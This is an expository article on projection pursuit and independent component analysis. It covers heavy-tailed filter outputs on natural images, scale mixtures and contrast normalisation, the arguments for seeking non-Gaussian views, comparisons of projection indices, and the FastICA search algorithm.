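Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, took 17,595 such patches from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They whitened the patches and trained a network to find 144 filters whose outputs were as independent as possible. This is a form of independent component analysis (ICA), which assumes that the data are linear mixtures of independent sources and tries to recover those sources. Most of the filters detected edges. The shorter conference version, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, reports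 106 oriented filters, 37 checkerboard patterns and one filter for overall brightness. The oriented filters resembled the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex, which suggested a reason why brains have edge detectors.

The outputs of these filters had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04. The right baseline is the average for methods that don't select for heavy tails, not a Gaussian's zero. On the same images, PCA filters averaged 3.74 and the standard whitening filters averaged 4.5.

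Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, credit Baddeley with observing in 1996 that even a filter with random weights gives heavy-tailed outputs on natural images, provided the weights average zero so that overall brightness cancels. They note that this is hard to reconcile with the ICA model. If image patches were mixtures of independent sources, the outputs of random filters should become more Gaussian as the patches grow.

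Lyu and Simoncelli tested this on square blocks from ten images, with sides of 3, 7, 11 and 15 pixels. They subtracted the local mean brightness, applied ICA, and measured the kurtosis of random projections, over 22 million of them for the largest blocks. They did the same for two artificial data sets built from each set of blocks. In one, they kept each point's length but randomized its direction, which removes any difference between directions. In the other, they drew each coordinate independently from its own histogram, as if ICA had found truly independent sources.

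With independent coordinates, the excess kurtosis of random projections ranged from roughly 2 to 13 for small blocks and moved toward zero as the blocks grew. For the real images, the average excess kurtosis at every block size was close to that of the data with random directions and well above that of the data with independent coordinates. Most of the heavy tail in a typical projection therefore came from the lengths of the data vectors. The kurtosis values for the real images were still somewhat more spread out than sampling error could explain, so some directions differed from others.

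Local contrast is the most convincing explanation. Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization*, observe that an edge or a corner produces responses in many filters at once, at several scales and orientations. The signs and relative sizes of these responses depend on the details of the edge, but the magnitude of every response grows in proportion to the edge's contrast. A patch of clear sky produces small responses in almost every filter, while a patch with a dark branch against the sky produces large ones. Contrast thus corresponds to the random size √V.

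Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, showed that scale mixtures are a good fit, both one at a time and jointly, for wavelet coefficients, which are the outputs of localised filters at a range of scales. When they estimated the hidden size from the image and divided the coefficients by it, the results were close to Gaussian.

The joint fit matters because a single histogram cannot distinguish an independent heavy-tailed source from a Gaussian whose size varies from point to point. *Random Cascades on Wavelet Trees* (Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky, 2001) lists many familiar heavy-tailed distributions that are scale mixtures of Gaussians, including the Laplace and Student's t, so a Laplace histogram could come from either.

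Examining two projections together can show whether independent sources or a common size makes them non-Gaussian. If the sources are independent, a large value of one projection gives no information about the other. If a common size is responsible, large values tend to occur at the same points, even when the projections are uncorrelated. In the two-size example, the second coordinate has a variance of 0.87 among points whose first coordinate is 0, and 1.50 among points whose first coordinate is 3. Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky call the corresponding plot for images a "bow tie" because the spread of one coefficient increases as its neighbour moves away from zero in either direction, which does not happen in images of pure noise.

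A rough estimate suggests that the ICA edge filters do stand out even after allowing for varying contrast, but by much less than their excess kurtosis of 10.04 implies. If varying contrast multiplies independent sources by a common factor, it multiplies the ratio of the fourth moment to the squared variance by the same amount in every direction. That ratio is the excess kurtosis plus 3, so it was 13.04 for the ICA filters, 6.74 for PCA and 7.5 for the whitening filters. If varying contrast explains all of the heavy tails in the PCA and whitening filters, dividing it out would leave the ICA filters with an excess kurtosis of between 2 and 3. The estimate is rough because PCA and whitening filters are not random directions and may pick up some structure of their own.

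Baddeley also objected that maximising kurtosis would produce filters only two pixels wide. Bell and Sejnowski accepted that their results partly supported this, since very thin edge detectors dominated their set of filters, but they did not agree that such filters were biologically implausible.

### Random directions as a baseline

The practical rule is to compare a direction with random directions in the same data, after the same centring and whitening. For whitened data, the average excess kurtosis over all directions follows from the lengths alone. By the earlier average for θᵢ⁴, the average of ⟨x, θ⟩⁴ for any point x is 3|x|⁴/(d(d+2)). Averaging over the points gives

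average excess kurtosis = 3M/(d(d+2)) − 3,

where M is the mean of |x|⁴. The analyst can compute this without drawing a single direction. To see how much the directions differ, however, it is necessary to draw a sample of them and look at the spread.

The table compares three populations in 100 dimensions. The third multiplies the independent Laplace coordinates by the random size from the two-size example.

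| Data | Average excess kurtosis over random directions | Excess kurtosis along an axis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Laplace coordinates | 0.09 | 3 |
| Gaussian with two sizes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Independent Laplace coordinates with two sizes | 0.86 | 4.5 |

An excess kurtosis of 0.75 would be unusual in the first data set, exactly average in the second and slightly below average in the third. The axes still stand out in the third data set, but only relative to a baseline of 0.86.

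In a finite sample, some of the spread in kurtosis across directions comes from sampling error, which is larger when the data have heavy tails. Lyu and Simoncelli's data with random directions can be used to measure this error. All directions in that data set are equivalent by construction, so any spread in its kurtosis values is due to sampling. If the spread in the real data is no wider, there is no evidence that any direction is special. A wider spread is evidence that some directions are special. However, a search that tries many directions needs a stricter test than a comparison with a random sample.

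The projection index can also include the baseline. Duembgen scores each view by its distance from a mixture of Gaussians estimated from the data, instead of from a single Gaussian. A view then scores high only if it differs from that mixture, so heavy tails that all views share no longer raise the score.

### Dividing by length

A more direct remedy is to give all the whitened points the same length before the search, by multiplying each point x by √d/|x|. In the two-size example, this spreads the points evenly over a sphere of radius √d. In 100 dimensions, the excess kurtosis in every direction drops from 0.75 to −0.06.

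Lyu and Simoncelli use a gentler version, radial Gaussianization, which changes the lengths to match the distribution of lengths in a Gaussian cloud of the same dimension, while preserving their order. If the whitened data look the same from all sides, the result is exactly Gaussian. No linear method can achieve this, because a rotation leaves the distribution of such data unchanged.

In their measurements on pairs of filter outputs from nearby positions in an image, PCA removed roughly 20% of the mutual information between the two outputs, and ICA removed no more than that. Radial Gaussianization removed nearly all of it when the positions were fewer than 16 pixels apart. At larger distances, where the outputs were already closer to independent, it could make them more dependent.

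If two independent coordinates are divided by their joint length, every point lands on a circle, so one coordinate determines the other up to its sign. This dependence is weaker in high dimensions, where a single coordinate contributes little to the length.

Normalising can also weaken the signal from a genuine source. Take a point in 100 dimensions with a value of 10 along one source and ordinary values, with variance 1, along the other 99. Its squared length is about 199 instead of the usual 100, because the source alone contributes 100. Rescaling the point to the usual length reduces the value of 10 to about 7.1. In 1,000 dimensions the same value falls only to about 9.5. Normalising also removes the distinction between groups that differ only in length, like the two in the two-size example.

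The lengths may be a nuisance or the main finding, so it makes sense to plot their histogram first and then run the search with and without normalisation. If a direction stands out only without normalisation, a few long points may be the cause, and the analyst can check this by looking at which points lie in the tails of the projection.

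## The argument that non-Gaussian projections are the informative ones

The fact that most views are nearly Gaussian does not by itself make the others worth finding. Cook and colleagues list six papers from 1987 to 1994 that score views by their distance from a Gaussian, and refer readers to Huber's *Projection Pursuit* and to Diaconis and Freedman for the arguments. Dayal, in *A New Algorithm for Exploratory Projection Pursuit* (2011), calls the idea the "central dogma" of the field's dominant school. It rests on four claims:

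- The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely, so after whitening a Gaussian view adds nothing.
- Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy.
- Most views of high-dimensional data are nearly Gaussian whatever the data, so a Gaussian view hardly distinguishes one data set from another.
- Non-Gaussian views are rare, so a non-Gaussian view calls for an explanation.

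The claims about covariance and entropy concern exact Gaussians, while the other two concern the typical direction in a data set. None of them implies that data with Gaussian projections lack structure.

### Mean and covariance

If the data come from a multivariate Gaussian, every projection of the whitened data is a standard Gaussian, so a search for interesting projections should find none. Stuetzle's *Projection Pursuit* gives this as one of two reasons for scoring projections by their distance from a Gaussian. The other is that most projections are close to Gaussian.

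In the discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper, K. V. Mardia concluded that an analyst can test the whole data set for Gaussian shape and skip the search if the data pass. Fisher's iris measurements fail such a test, but Rao's cork tree data pass it. Jones and Sibson agreed that projection pursuit is worthwhile only for non-Gaussian data, but thought a preliminary test would suit only very large data sets.

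The argument is sound when every projection is Gaussian, but it is weaker for a single Gaussian projection of non-Gaussian data. Once an analyst knows that a whitened projection is Gaussian, there is nothing more to learn from its shape. But the projection could have had another shape, so learning that it is Gaussian is informative. For example, even random filters applied to photographs have heavy-tailed outputs, so a filter with Gaussian output would be surprising.

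A histogram also doesn't show which data point falls in which bin. Suppose a biologist's whitened measurements are exactly Gaussian, and an animal's lifespan depends only on its position along one direction. The histogram along that direction is the same as along any other, so the biologist needs data on lifespans to find the direction.

### Maximum entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For a density f it is −∫ f log f, with natural logarithms here. A short calculation shows why the Gaussian has the most. Let f have mean 0 and variance 1, let φ be the standard Gaussian density, and define

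D = ∫ f(x) log( f(x)/φ(x) ) dx.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if f and φ are the same. Since −log φ(x) equals x²/2 + ½ log 2π, and x² averages 1 under f, the average of −log φ(x) is ½ + ½ log 2π, or 1.419, whatever the shape of f. D is therefore 1.419 minus the entropy of f. Because D is never negative, no distribution with variance 1 has an entropy above 1.419, and only the Gaussian has an entropy equal to it.

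| Shape, with variance 1 | Entropy | D |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.419 | 0 |
| Laplace | 1.347 | 0.072 |
| Uniform | 1.242 | 0.176 |
| Exponential | 1.000 | 0.419 |
| Two equal Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.503 | 0.916 |

D is also the average evidence per data point against a Gaussian, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. On average, about 26 points from a uniform distribution are enough to favour the uniform over the Gaussian by 100 to 1. A Laplace distribution requires about 64 points.

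Mixing independent quantities produces a distribution closer to maximum entropy. Adding two independent uniform variables and rescaling the sum to variance 1 gives a triangular distribution with D = 0.023, down from 0.176. A view with a large D is therefore unlikely to be an even mixture of many independent quantities. This is a better reason to look for low entropy than the fact that the Gaussian has maximum entropy, and methods that recover sources start from it.

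Whether the Gaussian has the greatest entropy depends on what is held fixed and how entropy is defined. Fixing the variance is natural after whitening, but the uniform distribution has the greatest entropy if the range is fixed instead, and the Laplace does if the mean absolute deviation is fixed. Jones and Sibson showed that Friedman and Tukey's original score, applied to whitened data, essentially estimates ∫ f², which corresponds to a different kind of entropy. Among densities with variance 1, this integral is smallest for a parabola that falls to zero at about ±2.24, so the score in effect measured departures from a parabola. Jones and Sibson replaced it with ∫ f log f because they found the Gaussian a far more plausible standard for an uninteresting distribution.

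In *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008), Diaconis and Salzman define projections suited to discrete data and prove that, for most data sets, most of these projections are close to uniform. The standard of comparison is therefore the uniform distribution. In one example, they mark each of five syllable positions in Plato's *Sophist* as long or short. The share of short syllables lies between 0.45 and 0.53 at every position, so these simple projections show little. The uniform distribution has the greatest entropy on a finite set of values, so the typical projection is again close to maximum entropy. Diaconis and Salzman regard this as an independent reason for Huber's proposal to look for projections with low entropy.

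If only the variance of a projection is known, the Gaussian is the distribution that assumes least, and D measures how far the true distribution is from it. But a large D does not necessarily make a projection important. A column of serial numbers has a uniform distribution, so its D is 0.176, more than twice that of a Laplace source, even though the numbers only label the rows.

### What a typical view can tell

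Suppose an analyst has 1,000 whitened points in 100 dimensions, drawn at random either from a Gaussian or from the corners of a cube. A random projection of the cube has an excess kurtosis of about −0.06, compared with 0 for the Gaussian. The sampling error is about 0.15, so after one random projection the analyst is nearly as uncertain as before. A projection along one of the cube's axes has an excess kurtosis close to −2, which clearly distinguishes it from the Gaussian.

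This is the strongest reason to avoid typical views, and *Refining Invariant Coordinate Selection via Local Projection Pursuit* (Dümbgen, Gysel and Perler, 2021) cites it in support of Huber's case. Hall and Li proved a related result about pairs of directions. They fixed one direction in whitened data and looked for a second whose average projection, plotted against the projection onto the first, gives the most curved line. In high dimensions, even that line is nearly straight for most choices of the first direction. An analyst who picks one axis of a scatterplot at random can therefore expect little curvature in this average, however carefully they choose the other axis.

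A Gaussian projection is much stronger evidence that the data are Gaussian when a thorough search has found no less Gaussian one than when its direction was chosen at random. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the one-dimensional projections of a distribution together determine it completely. If the projection that scores highest for non-Gaussianity is exactly Gaussian, then every projection is, and so the data are Gaussian. Apart from sampling error, a Gaussian histogram of that projection would therefore be conclusive.

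Some views are Gaussian for a reason other than the Diaconis–Freedman effect. In *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, Meckes suggests that a view might be interesting if it is closer to Gaussian than the theorem explains. Meckes compares this with sums of independent variables, where unusually fast convergence to the Gaussian also points to some other cause.

The two-size data from the previous section illustrate this. Suppose 99 coordinates share the random size that gives every direction an excess kurtosis of 0.75, and the hundredth is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. A random view has an excess kurtosis of about 0.74, but the view along the hundredth axis has exactly 0. Any score based on distance from a Gaussian ranks this axis last, although it is the only one that the random size does not affect. A score based on distance from the typical view would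 distinguish it. Meckes's test would need a sharp bound on how close typical views come to a Gaussian, and the 2008 paper does not claim that its bounds are sharp.

### From rare to interesting

Rarity does make a view informative about its direction. In the earlier example with 100 Laplace coordinates, only a fraction of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of all directions had an excess kurtosis above 1. Learning that a direction is one of these narrows the possibilities by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, or about 57 bits, whereas learning that it looks Gaussian rules out almost nothing.

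But non-Gaussian projections may occur in many data sets even if they are rare among the directions of each one. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, every non-Gaussian distribution has some non-Gaussian projections, so their existence is not surprising. A program that searches for them will also find them more often than random sampling of directions would. If there are many more dimensions than points, it can even find them by chance in structureless Gaussian data, as Bickel, Kur and Nadler showed in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (2018).

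Stuetzle describes a successful search using six measurements on 100 genuine and 100 forged Swiss banknotes. The two largest principal components clearly separate the genuine notes from the forgeries. A projection pursuit search that did not use the labels found a view suggesting that the forgeries themselves fall into two groups, which the principal components had not shown. The two groups could mean that the counterfeit money came from two sources.

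Other exceptions have dull explanations. Gower recalled asking Tukey how to interpret views of several thousand 3 × 3 orthogonal matrices, each treated as a point in nine dimensions. The rows of such a matrix have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of its columns. These constraints produce circles and hyperbolas in two-dimensional sections of the data. If the matrices are drawn uniformly at random, each entry has a uniform distribution from −1 to 1, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2. A search for non-Gaussian projections would therefore favor all nine axes, although the distributions along them follow from the definition of an orthogonal matrix. Gower concluded that striking patterns do not always come from interesting features, which may themselves fail to produce informative views.

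Jones and Sibson's beetle data support this. Their score for a view is ∫ f log f, computed from a smoothed histogram. With this smoothing, a Gaussian scores about −1.50. The best view they print scores −1.32 and splits one species from the other two. The three-species view that Gower had pointed to, which they found using the species labels, scores −1.43, the same as a view they call "simply not very interesting".

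### Structure that single views miss

Gaussian projections can hide a strong relationship between two directions. Let X be a standard Gaussian variable, and let Y be either X or −X, depending on the toss of a fair coin. X and Y are uncorrelated standard Gaussians, so the data are already white. Neither axis shows anything unusual, but the scatterplot consists of two crossed diagonal lines.

A search over single directions would find part of the structure here. Projecting the points onto (0.707, 0.707) sends half of them to exactly 0 and gives the rest a Gaussian distribution with variance 2, so the excess kurtosis is 3. The projection onto (0.707, −0.707) has the same histogram. However, a scatterplot is needed to see that the points at zero in one projection are exactly the points away from zero in the other.

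The Cramér–Wold theorem guarantees that non-Gaussian data have at least one non-Gaussian projection, but not that the difference is large enough to notice. Suppose we draw ten independent standard Gaussian numbers and keep the draw only if an even number of them are negative. Any nine coordinates of the kept points are still independent standard Gaussians, because the tenth can take whichever sign makes the count even. The data are white and the scatterplot of any two coordinates is exactly Gaussian, even though the signs of any nine coordinates determine the sign of the tenth.

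This rule is practically undetectable in any single projection. The first nine moments of a projection depend only on averages of products of at most nine coordinates, so they match those of a Gaussian exactly. The tenth moment of a standard Gaussian is 945, and the tenth moment of every projection is within 3.8 of this. A Fourier calculation shows that the cumulative distribution of every projection stays within 0.0015 of the Gaussian's. With 10,000 points, the sampling error near the median is about 0.005, so even an analyst who could inspect every projection would probably not detect the rule. But multiplying the ten coordinates of each point reveals it immediately, because the product is never negative.

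Projection pursuit therefore misses some strong and simple relationships. Jones and Sibson acknowledged a limit of this kind, writing that the method is good only at displaying fairly simple, clear-cut structure.

### Choosing what counts as dull

Gower accepted that the Gaussian is dull, but thought the uniform distribution was dull too, and perhaps any distribution with a single peak. G. A. Barnard agreed that the uniform is dull, especially for data gathered through a "window" onto a wider population. D. L. Banks and G. A. Young wanted scores to respond to bumps rather than to heavy tails or asymmetry.

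Whether a view is dull depends on what the analyst wants to find. An analyst looking for clusters could dismiss every single-peaked view, but would then miss other discoveries. Bell and Sejnowski's edge filters, for example, stood out because their outputs had heavy tails, not separate peaks. *Projection pursuit based on Gaussian mixtures and evolutionary algorithms* (2019) suitably limits its claim to clusters, saying that Gaussian views are likely to be less informative for displaying them.

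Marriott raised the more basic objection that recommending a score because the Gaussian minimises it judges a method by the views it tries to avoid. Jones and Sibson called this a valid point and replied with Huber's observation that most views of most high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Most views therefore score near the minimum, and high scores are rare.

Their reply explains why it matters which projections score lowest, but it doesn't settle how to rank those that score highest. In the same discussion, J. Rodney Jee compared the entropy score with Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log density. Among distributions with a given variance, both are lowest for a Gaussian, yet they can rank the same view at opposite extremes. When Jee applied them to three equal Gaussian clusters centred on three corners of a square, the view that separated all three clusters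 had the highest Fisher information of any view and the lowest entropy score.

Jones and Sibson had already conceded that departure from a Gaussian need not "always and only" lead to interesting views. They started by asking what makes a view uninteresting because they doubted that anyone could define interest without mixing up different kinds of it. They noted that one of the most impressive results of Friedman and Tukey's score was not a cluster in the usual sense. A score that measures departure from a Gaussian can respond to clusters, outliers and curves without the analyst choosing among them beforehand. It also gives the search an ordinary null hypothesis, a Gaussian cloud that looks the same from all sides, and the analyst can simulate data from it for comparison.

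This is a good defence of the Gaussian as a default, but it doesn't rule out other reference distributions. Dayal argues that the success of projection indices has little to do with which distribution they use as the uninteresting one. Friedman and Tukey, for example, found structure with a score that measured departures from a parabola. *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution* also defines what is uninteresting and looks for everything else, and it suggests that a Laplace distribution could replace the Gaussian.

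More recent methods let the analyst choose the reference. *Informative Data Projections* (2015) scores a view by how much it tells a particular user, whose existing beliefs are represented by a probability distribution. A view of serial numbers would score low for someone who expected them to be evenly spread. *Is this normal?* (2025) compares new data with a fixed multivariate Gaussian, which might describe past measurements of healthy people. If new patients differ from that population only in their average, the method can detect the difference, which centring and whitening the new sample on its own would remove.

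The argument for non-Gaussian views therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the "central dogma". If a view of whitened data is further from Gaussian than sampling variation can explain, the data have structure that their mean and covariance don't capture, and the view shows a direction in which that structure is visible. This is a good reason to examine such views first, but their value depends on information outside the histogram. Species labels confirmed that the beetle clusters were real groups. The pattern in the orthogonal matrices is already explained by their definition.

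## How projection pursuit scores and searches directions

A projection pursuit program needs an index, which scores each histogram, and a search, which moves from one direction to another with a higher score. The common indices all score the Gaussian at or near the minimum, but they rank other shapes very differently. In the formulas below, the data are centred and whitened, z₁, …, zₙ are the projections onto a direction θ, and f is their density.

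### Indices based on the density

The index in *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis* is the product s(θ)·d(θ), where s(θ) is the spread of the projected points, measured without the most extreme ones, and d(θ) is their local density. In a simple version, each pair of projected points closer than a chosen distance h adds h − |zᵢ − zⱼ| to d(θ), and pairs further apart add nothing.

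Jones and Sibson worked out what this product measures. Whitening makes the spread nearly the same in every direction, so only d(θ) matters. The contributions from the neighbours of one point add up to the height of a smoothed histogram at that point, apart from a constant. Summing over all the points therefore estimates the average height, which is ∫ f². The parabola mentioned earlier, which minimises this integral, is

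f(z) = 3(5 − z²)/(20√5) for |z| < √5,

and gives a value of 0.268. The Gaussian has 0.282 and the uniform distribution 0.289, so the index hardly distinguishes these three shapes. Marriott objected that Friedman and Tukey had used a much smaller h than this analysis assumes, in order to pick out dense spots rather than to smooth the whole histogram.

Adding 1.419 to Jones and Sibson's replacement, ∫ f log f, gives the quantity D from the previous section, also known as negentropy. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, consider negentropy close to ideal statistically but very hard to compute, because the program has to estimate the density first.

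Fisher information, ∫ (f′)²/f, equals 1 for the Gaussian. It depends on how steeply the density rises and falls, so narrow peaks score high.

### Indices based on averages

A program that uses ∫ f log f has to smooth a new histogram at every step. Jones and Sibson wanted something faster. If f = φ(1 + ε), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and ε is small, then negentropy is approximately ½∫ φε². Writing ε in terms of the third and fourth cumulants, κ₃ and κ₄, gives the moment index

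κ₃²/12 + κ₄²/48.

The program can calculate the third and fourth moments of the whole data set once and then score any direction without going back to the data. In 10 dimensions there are 935 of these moments, and the method saves work if the data set has more than about 100 points. In 100 dimensions there are 4.6 million, and it saves work only with more than about 46,000 points.

A projection with two clusters shows why the moment index needs both the third and fourth cumulants. If the clusters are very narrow and contain shares p and 1 − p of the points, the excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This is −2 for equal clusters and about 15 when one cluster has 5% of the points. *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data* (Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) gives the usual rule of thumb that minimising kurtosis finds clusters of similar size and maximising it finds outliers.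 When the smaller cluster has about 21% of the points, the excess kurtosis is zero, but the third cumulant is 1.41, so the index still gives the projection a clearly positive score.

Moments are sensitive to outliers, since a single value of 10 contributes 10,000 to the sum of fourth powers. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend functions that grow more slowly. Their index is proportional to

[E G(z) − E G(ν)]²,

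where E denotes an average and ν is a standard Gaussian variable. A common choice for G is G(u) = log cosh u, which is close to u²/2 near zero and to |u| − 0.69 far from it, so a value of 10 contributes only 9.3. The average for a Gaussian is 0.375. Heavy-tailed distributions usually have a lower average and light-tailed ones a higher average, and squaring the difference gives both a positive score. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can take the place of G. A purely quadratic G would be useless, because whitening gives every projection the same average square.

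The table compares the indices on five shapes with variance 1. The clusters are Gaussians with standard deviation 0.2, and the last column gives the log-cosh difference before squaring.

| Shape | ∫ f² | Negentropy | Moment index | Fisher information | Log-cosh difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.282 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Laplace | 0.354 | 0.072 | 0.188 | 2 | −0.036 |
| Uniform | 0.289 | 0.176 | 0.030 | infinite | 0.027 |
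| Two equal clusters | 0.705 | 0.916 | 0.071 | 25 | 0.053 |
| Three clusters, weights 1:4:1 | 0.705 | 0.742 | 0 | 25 | −0.015 |

The moment index scores the Laplace distribution more than twice as high as two well-separated clusters, while negentropy scores the clusters more than twelve times as high as the Laplace. The approximation behind the moment index assumes a nearly Gaussian shape, which the clusters don't have. Jones and Sibson knew they would be applying it to shapes far from Gaussian and relied on their experience that it worked in practice. Fisher information is infinite for the uniform distribution because the density has vertical edges.

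Friedman proposed another index, based on Legendre polynomials. Hall's *On Polynomial-Based Projection Indices for Exploratory Projection Pursuit* compared it with a version that uses Hermite functions. Both can estimate the least Gaussian direction with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, but one does so only for data with extremely light tails.

### Marriott's three clusters

The last row of the table is Marriott's example from the first section. Put three narrow clusters at −a, 0 and a, with shares of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. The variance is 2 · (1/6) · a² = a²/3, and the fourth central moment is 2 · (1/6) · a⁴ = a⁴/3. The fourth cumulant is therefore

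a⁴/3 − 3(a²/3)² = a⁴/3 − a⁴/3 = 0.

The third and fifth cumulants are zero because the distribution is symmetric. Giving each cluster the same Gaussian spread leaves the cumulants above the second unchanged, because cumulants add and a Gaussian's are zero beyond that order. The sixth cumulant, −2a⁶/9, is the first to differ from a Gaussian's. Numerical analysts use the same three positions and weights to approximate averages over a Gaussian because the first five moments match.

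The problem also occurs near the exact ratio. If each outer cluster has a share p and the clusters are very narrow, the excess kurtosis is 1/(2p) − 3. This is −1.5 for three equal clusters and rises past zero as the middle cluster grows, but it is still only 0.33 at p = 0.15. Marriott pointed out that enlarging the middle group in the beetle data would make the three peaks more obvious but lower the moment score.

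Jones and Sibson argued that real data seldom combine small third and fourth cumulants with large higher ones. Marriott called this "most emphatically false" for mixtures with several peaks. Jones and Sibson replied that the example showed a limitation of the index but didn't undermine it. Their defence is reasonable for a fast first search, but a low moment score is poor evidence that a view has no clusters. Negentropy gives the same three clusters a score ten times that of a Laplace distribution.

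### Jee's comparison

Negentropy can also rank a three-peaked view below a two-peaked one, as it did for Jee's three clusters from the previous section. Their centres are (2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and projecting onto the diagonal through the first two separates all three. Jee used the exact mixture, so there was no error from smoothing a sample. Of the indices compared, only Fisher information ranked the three-peaked view first.

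A rough formula explains the disagreement. Suppose a projection consists of well-separated Gaussian clusters with shares pᵢ, each with standard deviation σ, and has a total standard deviation S. Then

- Fisher information, after rescaling the projection to variance 1, is about (S/σ)², and
- negentropy is about log(S/σ) + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Fisher information depends only on how narrow the clusters are compared with the whole view, while negentropy also depends on how the points are divided among them. The sum Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is −0.64 for a 2:1 split and −1.10 for three equal groups, so dividing the points evenly among three clusters lowers the negentropy.

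If each cluster has a variance of 0.2, the diagonal view has a Fisher information of about 27 and a negentropy of 0.56. For the projection onto the horizontal axis, where two of the clusters coincide, the values are 19 and 0.83, so the two indices rank these views in opposite orders.

Jee also tried both indices on the seven-dimensional particle physics data from Friedman and Tukey's paper. Entropy led to views much like the ones they had published. Fisher information led to a similar view and to another that scored significantly higher, which Jee thought more interesting. Jones and Sibson suspected that this advantage might disappear in ordinary samples, because Fisher information requires the slope of the log density, which is harder to estimate than the density itself.

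### The search, step by step

Most programs follow the same procedure, whichever index they use:

1. Subtract the mean from the data.
2. Whiten the data.
3. Choose a starting direction, such as a principal axis or a random direction.
4. Calculate which small turn of the direction raises the index fastest, take a step that way, and rescale the direction to length one. Repeat until the score stops rising.
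5. Save the view and remove the structure it shows.
6. Start again from another direction, until new views show nothing of interest.

Step 5 keeps the search from finding the same view repeatedly. Friedman warned that without it, an analyst can't easily tell whether a new view shows additional structure or reflects something already found. The simplest method, often used in ICA programs, is to require each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. In whitened data, this makes the projections uncorrelated. In Gower's whitened triangle of clusters, a search that uses the third cumulant first finds a lopsided view in which two clusters coincide. Requiring the next direction to be perpendicular then leaves only one choice, which gives the symmetric view that separates all three clusters, even though that view has the lowest score.

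Perpendicular directions are a poor choice when the informative views aren't perpendicular to each other. Friedman and Tukey instead split off each cluster they found and searched inside it separately. Another option is to reshape the projection already found into a Gaussian, leave the perpendicular coordinates unchanged, and search the altered data.

### FastICA

Hyvärinen and Oja's FastICA algorithm, which researchers have also applied to the activations of language models, replaces the small steps of gradient ascent with larger jumps. For whitened data x and a current direction w, one update is

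w⁺ = E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)] w,

followed by dividing w⁺ by its length. Here wᵀx is the projection of x onto w, g is the derivative of G, and g′ is the derivative of g. For log cosh, g is the hyperbolic tangent.

The first term is the gradient of E G(wᵀx). It is an average of the data points, each weighted by a function of its projection. With G(u) = u⁴/4, the weight is the cube of the projection, so a point that projects to 10 has 1,000 times the weight of one that projects to 1. If the weight is instead the hyperbolic tangent of the projection, the ratio is only about 1.3.

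For Gaussian data, the first term would equal the second, E[g′(wᵀx)] w. The subtraction therefore removes the part that Gaussian data would produce, and what remains points toward non-Gaussian structure. The formula, which needs no step size, comes from Newton's method, simplified by treating the average of xxᵀg′(wᵀx) as a multiple of the identity matrix.

The fourth-power version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the whitened data are a rotation of independent sources with variance 1, and let w₁, …, w_d be the weights of w on the sources. The first term then has components κᵢwᵢ³ + 3wᵢ, where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of source i, and the second term subtracts 3wᵢ, so one update turns wᵢ into κᵢwᵢ³. When all the sources have the same kurtosis, each update cubes the ratios between the weights. If one weight starts 10% larger than the next, it is about 13 times as large after three updates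 and over 2,000 times as large after four.

In the earlier example with 100 Laplace coordinates, random search would take billions of years to find a direction with excess kurtosis above 1, while FastICA with exact averages would find one in a few updates.

Real averages come from a finite sample, so they have sampling error. A random starting direction in 100 dimensions typically has a largest weight of about 0.27, which the first update turns into 3 × 0.27³, or about 0.06. With 1,000 points, the sampling error in each component is about 0.12, so the first update is mostly noise. The error falls to about 0.012 with 100,000 points, and the signal is clear.

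### Local maxima

A hill-climbing search stops at the first local maximum it reaches, even if others are much higher. Jones and Sibson saw an advantage in this, because an analyst usually wants several views. They ran steepest ascent from random starts and from the principal axes, and found that the same few maxima kept recurring.

Friedman had a worse experience, reporting in the discussion of their paper that simple gradient methods were generally inadequate because sampling fluctuations create a very large number of low peaks, which trap the search unless it starts near an important one. Individual points cause some of these peaks, since a point far from the centre can look like an outlier when projected onto its own direction. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described Friedman's remedy, which is to start with a method that doesn't use slopes until the search is near a substantial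 peak, then use a gradient method to climb it.

Jones and Sibson answered that they limited the number of uninteresting peaks by smoothing the histograms more. But too much smoothing also removes interesting views. The number of variables probably explains part of the disagreement. Jones and Sibson's published example had six, whereas Friedman described the problem with outlying points as serious in higher dimensions.

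The projection index also becomes flatter as the dimension grows. If one direction is non-Gaussian and all the perpendicular ones are Gaussian noise, a direction at angle α to the non-Gaussian one has cos⁴α times its excess kurtosis. At 45 degrees this is a quarter of the maximum. A typical random direction in 100 dimensions is about 84 degrees away and has about a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

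Zhang, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Squintability and Other Metrics for Assessing Projection Pursuit Indexes*, measured how much the shape of the landscape matters. Their "squintability" is the share of the possible improvement in the index that a search has made once it has halved its distance to the best view. On data containing a sine wave in four dimensions, squintability ranged from 0.57 for an index based on fitted splines to 0.08 for one called "skinny", whose score rises only very close to the best view.

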